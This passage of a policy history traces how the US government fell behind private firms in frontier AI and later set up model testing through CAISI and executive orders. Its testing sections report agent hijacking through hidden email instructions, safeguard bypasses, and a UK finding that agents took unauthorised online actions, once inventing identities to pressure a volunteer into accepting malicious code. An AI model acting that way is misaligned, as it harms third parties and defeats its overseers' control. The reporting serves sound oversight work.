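Outsiders usually make such estimates by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price of renting them. The GPT-2 figure assumes 32 of Google's AI chips running for 168 hours, at about $8 per chip per hour. Like many estimates for the later models, it leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of collecting data.

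The cost grew more than 11,000-fold in the six years from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, or nearly fivefold a year. Grogan also cites an academic estimate of 2.4-fold a year for frontier models in general, which is a better guide to the industry than a comparison of two models from one company. Even at that rate, the cost grows about 80-fold in five years, so an agency that started with a $5 million project would need about $400 million for its successor.

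Some later models broke the pattern. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million, excluding earlier research, for a model that matched one of OpenAI's best in early 2025. OpenAI used less computing power for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Grogan concludes that the enormous costs were never technically necessary and helped justify high company valuations. He may be right about some of the spending, but DeepSeek could draw on years of published research and rivals' results that nobody had in 2020.

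### Customers and data centres

The government was the only buyer of the first integrated circuits. Google, by contrast, had a use for language models before the public had heard of them. In October 2019 it started using a transformer called BERT in its search engine, at first for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Better search results helped sell advertising, so the research could pay for itself without a separate product. OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release.

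OpenAI's history shows how much funding depended on the prospect of sales. It began in 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges but received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors, and Microsoft put in $1 billion that year. Microsoft's total later reached about $13 billion, and Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic, according to Grogan.

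Microsoft, Amazon and Google were well placed to invest because they already ran cloud businesses, which rent out computing power from large data centres. They had the buildings, the electricity contracts and the engineers. They also got some of their investment back, because OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of it renting computers from them. A government agency could have funded the same work with a grant, but the money would have gone to the cloud companies and not returned to the agency.

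Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have spent more than $2 trillion on buildings and equipment over their lifetimes, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. They first built their data centres for online shopping, search, email and social media. The Pentagon had no comparable income that would grow as it added computers.

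### Researchers outside the clearance system

People who work on classified projects need a security clearance, which the government normally gives only to American citizens. This excludes many AI researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2019, and found that more than two-thirds of the top researchers working in the United States had earned their first degrees abroad. Some had since become citizens, so the share who could not get a clearance was smaller. Six of the eight inventors of the transformer came from outside the United States.

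Clearances cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the university research that DARPA pays for is unclassified and foreign students work on it. They would have mattered more if an agency had tried to build a frontier model in a secure laboratory. The agency would have had to recruit from the minority of the field who could get clearances, and its government salaries would have had to compete with companies such as Google, which in 2013 paid about $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton and two of his students.

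Some researchers also did not want to work for the military. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

### Comparing the budgets

The Pentagon now wants to spend far more on AI than it did when these companies were starting out. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War asks Congress for $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, meaning mostly data centres and chips under government control. It also requests $2.4 billion for a largely classified programme called AI-Enabled Deterrence and $0.5 billion for projects meant to speed up the use of AI. The three requests total $48.9 billion.

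Amazon plans $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Together, they plan to spend up to $828 billion, about 17 times the Pentagon's request.

The ratio depends a lot on what counts as AI. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and chips, which probably overlaps with the $46 billion. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems together. The Pentagon also lists $53.6 billion for drones under the same heading as AI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan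 under DAWG* (2026) puts the request for the office in charge of the drone work at $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before. Many drones use AI, but most of this money is for things like aircraft, logistics and defences against enemy drones.

| What counts as Pentagon AI spending | Request ($ billion) | Companies' spending as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The secure data centre plan (DefenseScoop) | 29.5 | 28 |
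| The three AI items (Department of War) | 48.9 | 17 |
| AI and joint command systems (MeriTalk) | 58.5 | 14 |
| The three AI items and drones (Department of War) | 102.5 | 8 |

By any of these definitions, the companies are building much more computing capacity than the Pentagon could. Amazon's planned spending alone is more than four times the $48.9 billion. Even if Congress approved its full request, the Pentagon would still buy commercial models.

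Congress may not approve the $48.9 billion, which is part of a $350 billion request for one-time money outside the regular defence budget. The request would need a separate bill, and senators were already doubtful about such a bill in June, according to *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026). In the autumn, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moved nearly $69 billion of the request into the regular budget for programmes including F-35 fighters, missile defence and drones. The companies' figures are also forecasts, but the companies had spent most of the money by October.

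The two figures also measure different things. Capital spending leaves out researchers' salaries but covers all buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses, and most of the new data centres will serve ordinary customers. The Pentagon's figure leaves out the Department of Energy and most intelligence spending. The ratio also doesn't show that the government is too poor to compete, since $48.9 billion is only 3.4 per cent of the Pentagon's total request of $1.45 trillion.

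A ratio from 2026 cannot explain decisions made in 2018 or 2019. The gap was also wide then, but a frontier model cost very little by military standards.

### Whether the government missed its chance

Judging by its funds and computers, the US government could have invested in a model like GPT-3 but missed the opportunity. DARPA's $2 billion for AI Next was at least 400 times the estimated cost of training GPT-3. One of the national security agencies also had suitable computers. Sierra, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore installed in 2018 for nuclear weapons work, had 17,280 Nvidia V100 chips, the type on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Microsoft's machine for OpenAI had about 10,000 graphics chips when the company announced it in 2020.

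But a training run is only the last step. The government would also have needed a team that knew how to do it and was free to try things that failed. It would have had to take Sierra off its nuclear arsenal work for a time or buy another machine. It would also have had to explain to Congress why a program that predicted the next word in a sentence was a military priority. In 2019, GPT-2 could write a fluent paragraph, but it made frequent mistakes and had no obvious use in war.

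*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) uses a competition in which scientists predict the shapes of proteins to show how badly past trends predicted what AI could do. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that rate, an analyst would have expected near-perfect results in the 2070s, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved them within a few years. The three researchers, who are connected with Los Alamos, write that "almost no one foresaw" broadly capable machine intelligence while the United States was drawing up its present defence plans.

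That is a fair defence of people who planned submarines and missiles decades ahead. It is less convincing for DARPA, whose job is to take risks on unproven technology, and it weakens with each year after 2017. By 2020 the scaling laws were public, and Ben Buchanan and a few others had drawn the right conclusion from them.

The government would have found keeping up much harder than starting. Private investors can accept a large loss on one company if another succeeds, and they can invest ten times as much when a product sells. Congress prefers more predictable programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that its priorities cannot be met by "one-time infusions of cash alone". Even private investors have become nervous. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five big spenders used more cash than they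 generated in the third quarter of 2026, and that worries about the cost contributed to a one-day fall of more than $1 trillion in the value of leading technology shares.

By not building its own model, the US government most likely lost a few years of experience. A defence project between about 2018 and 2021 could have produced a model near the frontier and a group of officials who understood it. The project probably could not have kept up once each new model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and companies could use sales to fund the next one.

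Two public projects abroad fit this view. The government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced a very large model called Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021, but private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba later produced China's leading models. In France, a team used a public supercomputer to train BLOOM, an open model slightly larger than GPT-3, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. The team finished in July 2022, two years after GPT-3, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 the following month.

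Public money had already contributed a good deal to AI by funding basic research, shared data and the training of scientists. But the results were open to everyone, so they gave the Pentagon no special access to the models companies built with them.

Agency records could show which explanation is closer to the truth. If DARPA's managers proposed training a large language model between 2018 and 2020 and their superiors turned them down, the government missed a chance that its own experts had seen. It would also matter whether the superiors refused for lack of money or lack of interest. If nobody proposed it, the agency either lacked people who followed the field closely or had too little evidence to act on. Requests for time on Sierra and the other Department of Energy machines would help distinguish these possibilities. To test the claim that public money had done its part, historians could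 trace the grants behind the research GPT-3 depended on and estimate how much of it would have gone ahead without them.

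## How the government fell behind, and its first responses

### Google and Project Maven

By 2017 American drones were sending back far more video than military analysts could watch. That April Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven to train software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google signed up in September as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that Google executives played the work down as a $9 million contract but expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

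In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Castelino 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). Several resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google then published AI principles, in which it promised not to develop weapons or surveillance that violated international norms.

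That October Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to hold the Pentagon's data in a commercial cloud. Fortune (2018) reported that Google was unsure the work would fit its principles and disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one company. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. In December 2022 it chose four companies, including Google, to share the replacement contract.

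The Maven dispute probably did little direct harm to the Pentagon's access to language models. Other contractors carried on with the drone work, and the language models of 2018 were of little use to an army. The indirect harm is harder to judge. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the protest made Google wary of any defence project, and the company did not remove its pledge on weapons until February 2025. Google had invented the transformer in 2017, so officials probably lost some contact with the people who best understood it.

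### A warning and a price

The Pentagon took AI seriously in these years but focused mostly on narrow systems. In June 2018 it opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whose first projects included predicting when helicopters would need repairs. It adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and set up the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in June 2022, according to the law firm note *DOD Devotes Resources to Responsible Adoption of Generative AI* (2023).

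GPT-3 changed little of this when it appeared in May 2020. Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University, and his colleagues studied how well it could write disinformation, but neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies announced a programme to match the model. They may have had a secret one, though no evidence of it has come to light. A federal task force planning shared computers for university researchers later wrote that GPT-3 "broke barriers" with its 175 billion parameters, or weights, HPCwire reported. The task force also estimated that training a model with 1.5 billion parameters cost about $1.6 million. The figure usually given for GPT-2, which was the same size, is $43,000, but the task force's estimate includes repeated runs to find the best settings.

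The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in August 2018, gave the broadest official warning. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Work, the founder of Project Maven, was his deputy. Its final report, in March 2021, urged the government to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*. VentureBeat reported that the commissioners called $40 billion of new investment a "modest down payment".

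NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* called for the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026, close to what the government spent on biomedical research. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and to raise science and technology from 2.3 to 3.4 per cent of its budget, according to CRA's *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021).

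The non-defence target implies figures of $4 billion in 2023, $8 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, publishes the official totals for comparison.

| Fiscal year | Implied by the commission's target ($ billion) | Official total ($ billion) | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 3.12 (spent) | 78% |
| 2024 | 8 | 2.98 (approved by Congress) | 37% |
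| 2025 | 16 | 3.32 (requested) | 21% |

The commission put the 2020 figure at just under $1 billion, so spending roughly tripled in three years and then stopped growing. The Pentagon also fell well short of its target, requesting only about $1.8 billion for AI in both 2024 and 2025.

Congress acted on some of the other proposals. The commission had urged bringing the chip industry back to the United States, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for it. The act also authorised much larger science budgets, but an authorisation only sets a ceiling. Congress has to provide the money in a separate law, and it often provided less than the ceiling, as SCSP (2024) complained. Schmidt founded SCSP to carry on the commission's work, so it had a stake in the target, but its figure of about $3 billion for federal AI research agrees with the official one.

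The commissioners were right that AI would matter greatly to national security, at a time when many specialists had doubts. CRA, which represents computing researchers, welcomed the proposed money but thought the report overestimated AI's reliability, saying that "much of AI doesn't currently work". The commissioners misjudged who would pay for AI, arguing that even the largest American technology firms could not compete with the resources of the Chinese state. Those firms and other investors went on to pay for the leading models.

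They also saw the industry's focus on machine learning as a weakness and wanted public money to support a wider range of approaches. Every frontier model since then has been built with machine learning. If Congress had funded the whole plan, the country would have had more AI researchers and more computers in universities, but probably not a government model to rival GPT-4.

### Restrictions after ChatGPT

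ChatGPT reached government offices as it did other workplaces, through employees who tried it on the web. Whatever they typed went to OpenAI's servers, and the company could keep it and use it to train later models. The Environmental Protection Agency was among the first agencies to block the site, in May 2023, citing legal, privacy and security concerns.

The Space Force followed on 29 September 2023, telling its members to stop using web-based generative AI on government computers because of the risk of "data aggregation". Hundreds of harmless questions from different officers, such as one about a satellite part, might together reveal a secret plan. The service's chief technology officer called the ban a temporary pause and expected the technology to transform the service's work. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, said that about 500 people had to stop using his company's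 product and that the decision would put the United States years behind China. He had a financial interest in opposing the ban, but officers did lose a useful tool before the Space Force had a replacement.

### Task Force Lima

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, set up Task Force Lima on 10 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT came out. She told it to evaluate generative AI, recommend how to use it, and monitor its use across the Department of Defense (*Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The armed services were already looking for ways to use language models in intelligence, planning and office work, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which ran the task force. One of the task force's jobs was to keep the services from duplicating each other's work.

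The task force began by asking people what they wanted to do with the models. It had collected more than 180 use cases by February 2024, according to Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024). By the end it had analysed hundreds of tasks and sorted them into 15 areas, the head of CDAO told DefenseScoop and other outlets. Some were military, such as command and control, while others, such as financial management, exist in any large company.

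CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists technical faults, including models that made things up and could not explain their answers. But it also reports that the private sector had usable models and was willing to work with the Pentagon. Even the most advanced trials were short of computing power. The purchasing rules suited hardware, which changes much less after delivery than a model does. Security approvals were also slow. Before anyone can run software on a military network, a designated official has to examine it, accept the risk and sign an "authority to operate". The task force wanted approvals that the whole department would accept, so that developers would not have to repeat the process for each command.

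Breaking Defense (2024) reported that CDAO closed Task Force Lima on 11 December 2024, a few months early, and replaced it with a permanent team that had $100 million to speed up adoption. The task force recommended that the Pentagon use commercial models wherever they were good enough and save its own research for military needs those models could not meet. It also wanted the department to expand its own experimental chatbots, such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT, so that staff would not paste sensitive material into public ones.

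The intelligence agencies had similar worries. *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2025), from the Defense Intelligence Agency's Office of the Inspector General, summarises an audit of whether administrative or technical barriers had held back the agency's use of AI. The auditors made ten recommendations in December 2024.

The NSA concentrated on security. On 28 September 2023 its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center to help protect American AI systems from theft and sabotage. The following April the centre and its foreign partners published advice on running AI systems safely, mostly for organisations using models built by others.

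### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it was instructions to federal agencies, but one part placed a duty on private companies. Biden based that duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to give priority to defence needs and to supply information about industry. He used only the power to collect information.

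Any company that was training a sufficiently large model, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its measures to protect the weights, and the results of its safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

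Training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the main threshold was more than 300 times higher. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, or a fifth of the threshold. Biden's advisers had set it to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the best available in 2023. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Large training runs usually achieve less than half of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic.

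Critics argued that Congress had written the Defense Production Act for wartime shortages, not to supervise software, though the Commerce Department had long used the same power to survey defence suppliers. Asking companies for information is also a mild use of a law that lets the government change their production priorities. The order gave officials no power to stop a training run or a release.

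Companies began reporting in early 2024, but the department did not publish what they said. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, was probably the first released model to pass 10²⁶ operations, by outside estimates. The reporting duty therefore ended just as models were reaching the size it was meant for, although officials may already have learned about some of them from companies' plans.

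### NSM-25

Executive Order 14110 gave White House staff 270 days to propose a memorandum on AI in national security. Biden signed the result, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), on 24 October 2024, 360 days after the order. In it, he acknowledged that the recent shift in AI had happened "mostly outside of Government" and that much of the computing power and expertise was in private hands (Biden, 2024). He contrasted this with radar, GPS and nuclear propulsion, which he credited to national security institutions.

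Biden told the agencies to help American companies stay ahead, protect them from foreign spies, test their models and buy more of them. He did not propose that the government build a frontier model of its own. He declared that letting foreign AI experts work in the United States was a national security priority, and he told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities. Many of the instructions had deadlines.

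| Task | Responsible | Days allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a working group on buying AI | Pentagon and Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 30 | 23 November 2024 |
| Review whether intelligence priorities cover threats to American AI | National Security Council staff and Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 90 | 22 January 2025 |
| Develop classified tests of models' hacking ability | NSA's AI Security Center | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
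| Develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Department of Energy | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | AI Safety Institute | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Recommend changes to the purchasing rules | The working group | 210 | 22 May 2025 |

Biden left office on day 88, so only the first of these deadlines fell within his term. Task Force Lima had found that the slow approval of AI for national security systems was one of the main obstacles. Biden also told agencies to speed up this approval, but set no deadline.

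Some work was finished sooner. Along with the memorandum, the White House published rules on acceptable military and intelligence uses of AI. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, formed a group with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and other agencies to test models for national security risks. By the end of the year the institute had published tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, although it had done the Anthropic test before Biden signed the memorandum. On 14 January 2025 Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to find federal land that companies could lease for AI data centres. Trump did not rescind NSM-25 until June 2026, so its remaining deadlines formally applied until then.

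### DeepSeek

On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning model", which works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known such model four months earlier. Before that release, OpenAI's staff had told officials at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors, Katrina Mulligan said in remarks reported by The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek caught up about five months after that conversation.

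OpenAI's forecast of the timing was therefore accurate. Mulligan said the surprise was that the first company to catch up was Chinese, and called it a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its American rivals and the government. Buchanan, by contrast, says the White House had been following DeepSeek since late 2023.

Both accounts could be true, because a few White House advisers could have been following a company that most of the government had never heard of. Buchanan has his own record to defend, but he and his colleagues had pressed for the 2022 controls on advanced chips, which gave them good reason to watch Chinese developers. They also left office on the day R1 came out. Any intelligence assessments of DeepSeek from 2024 would show how widely their knowledge had spread within the government.

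Froman's *DeepSeek* (2025) described Washington as fixated on the company in the last week of January. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. The Navy had told its members on 24 January not to use the company's models at all. Some Pentagon employees used its chatbot, which sent their questions to servers in China, for at least two days before the department began to block it. DeepSeek's Chinese ownership made the decision to restrict it much easier, and the agencies reacted within about a week, whereas the Space Force had taken ten months to restrict ChatGPT.

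Officials and experts disagreed over what DeepSeek's success showed about American policy. In testimony to the House science committee, Tim Fist quoted the company's founder as saying that its problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. Fist took this as a reason to keep the export controls. Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, thought the controls had also pushed Chinese engineers to find other methods. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him in May on China's progress: "I think they’re doing better than we think they are".

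### Ignorance, rules and choice

Ignorance is a reasonable explanation for most of the government's inaction in 2020, but a weaker one after March 2021, when Congress had the commission's warning and a cost estimate. From then on, money for research and computers was short mainly because Congress chose not to provide more.

By early 2023 anyone with a web browser could see what the models did, and rules became the larger obstacle. The Air Force did not release NIPRGPT, its experimental chatbot for unclassified work, until June 2024, more than 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The models of 2023 often invented facts, and nobody had good tests for military use. These were sensible reasons to keep the models away from targeting decisions, but they hardly explain why officers had to wait so long for a secure tool to summarise unclassified documents.

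OpenAI's own terms banned military use until January 2024, so the Pentagon could not have become an ordinary customer when ChatGPT came out. Microsoft offered OpenAI's models to government customers from June 2023, but agencies still had to approve them for their own networks.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, a decision his supporters would defend because they thought the order burdened American companies. The revocation meant that no federal rule required developers to report large training runs. Trump set up a voluntary system under Executive Order 14409 more than 16 months later.

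## How agencies find out what new models can do

Officials learn what a frontier model can do mainly by testing it, because they cannot follow its development as ARPA's managers followed the research they funded. They can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, negotiates the main agreements. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards for industry. The office took its third name, CAISSI, after Trump's "Super Intelligence" order, and NIST now uses that name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

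### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The testing of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a good example of the process because the testers published an unusually full account. Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. It gave the institute and its British counterpart access to the model before releasing it that October, and the two institutes published a joint report in November.

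The American testers measured hacking ability with 40 public challenges. In each one, a short piece of text, called a flag, is hidden in a program or computer that has a security weakness. The model can write and run commands, and it passes if it finds the flag. Claude solved 13 of the 40, while OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model the testers used for comparison, solved 14. That difference is too small to show which model was better at hacking. But the test did suggest that Anthropic was not about to release a model far more dangerous than those already on sale.

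The testers asked the model about laboratory work in biology, such as how to interpret a figure or alter a DNA sequence. They also measured how well it could write software and improve other AI systems. The joint report has no section on chemistry, although the commerce secretary later named chemical weapons as one of CAISI's priorities, along with hacking and biology.

If a model refuses a dangerous request, testers don't know whether it could have done the task. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. They test the safeguards separately. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, publicly known ways to bypass them worked in most cases.

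Experts from other agencies can join the tests and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI set up in November 2024. CAISI's newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where an intelligence officer can use what they know about how a foreign agency breaks into networks without revealing it to the developer.

Developers can use the findings to fix their products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for a customer. An attacker who combined them could, about half the time, take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The public usually learns only what CAISI or the developer chooses to publish.

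A high score shows that a model can do a task, but a model may also score low on a task it can do if the testers had too little time or gave it poor tools. Scores also don't measure how much the model would help a real attacker, who may already be skilled or have other sources. Researchers call this extra help "uplift". They can measure it by giving the same task to two groups of people, only one of which has the model, and comparing the results. In November 2026 CAISI asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on NIST's draft guidance for such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

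### Five companies and more than 40 evaluations

OpenAI also signed an agreement in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's instructions to CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

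CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. PYMNTS says all of them took place before the models were released. NIST is less clear, because it gives the total just after a sentence about tests both before and after release, but it confirms that some of the models were still unreleased. CAISI has not published most of the results, so outsiders can't tell how often a test led a developer to change or delay a model.

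### Reports on Chinese models

CAISI has published much more about Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to, and no agreement with a developer restricts what it can publish about them. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, so CAISI can test them without asking the companies.

CAISI's first such report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the largest gap in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious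 requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The testers also tried "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user. An email might contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American models. This matters to any agency or contractor that lets a model read outside documents.

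Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the report as proof that "American AI dominates". His department, which includes CAISI, therefore both promotes the American industry and judges its rivals. CAISI also keeps some of its tests private, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole comparison. But its later reports do more than promote American products. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found growing depth in China's AI industry. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

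That July CAISI reported on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software attacks, but it appeared harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. The report compares models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task (NIST 2026). If one model has even odds of solving a task, or a 50 per cent chance, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91 per cent.

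### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It started with £100 million and has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI, its American counterpart, received $10 million from Congress for 2024, but it can also call on experts from the NSA and the weapons laboratories.

The British institute has no more legal power than CAISI to demand a model. It relies on the goodwill of companies that are mostly American, and has kept it partly by being useful to them. It has also published more than CAISI about what American models can do. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete every step, and did so in three of its ten attempts. The simulation had no human defenders, so the result shows what the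 model could do to a poorly guarded network rather than a well-run one.

On 4 August 2026 the institute also disclosed that, in its own tests, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports the worst case, in which an agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

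### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model publicly. Mythos could find thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software and write programs to exploit them, and Anthropic feared that attackers would use it faster than defenders could make repairs. It shared the model with about 50 organisations so that they could fix their software first. When Anthropic proposed adding another 70, the White House objected, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government and all the other users. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* put the number of recipients at 150 by June.

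Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell told Wall Street executives to take Mythos seriously and use it to look for weaknesses in their defences. Bessent called it a "step change" and expected other companies to follow. Epoch AI (2026) found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting weaknesses, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

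Anthropic had decided to hold Mythos back, but no federal rule would have stopped it from releasing the model. This made the White House reconsider its opposition to safety testing. By early May, its officials were discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Some officials compared their ideas to the Food and Drug Administration's process for approving medicines before companies can sell them.

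Trump invited technology executives to the Oval Office on 21 May to watch him sign a milder order, then cancelled. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. The draft had asked developers for up to 90 days of early access. The version Trump signed on 2 June was almost the same but asked for 30 days. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

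### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the full text of the order. Its testing system works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security, develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for hacking ability.
2. The NSA director decides whether a model has passed the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the White House's cyber and science advisers, and others.
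3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that organisations such as power companies and banks can strengthen their defences early.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, who may have it for some time before everyone else. Several news reports instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered a week would still be within the order's terms.

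The order covers only hacking. It sets no benchmark for biological or chemical weapons, and does not address whether a model might escape its developer's control. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can compare the weaknesses they have found and agree on which to fix first. The clearinghouse may be as useful as the testing, because models like Mythos can find weaknesses much faster than engineers can fix them.

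Trump ruled out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that he would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress to create such a requirement. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

### How voluntary the system is

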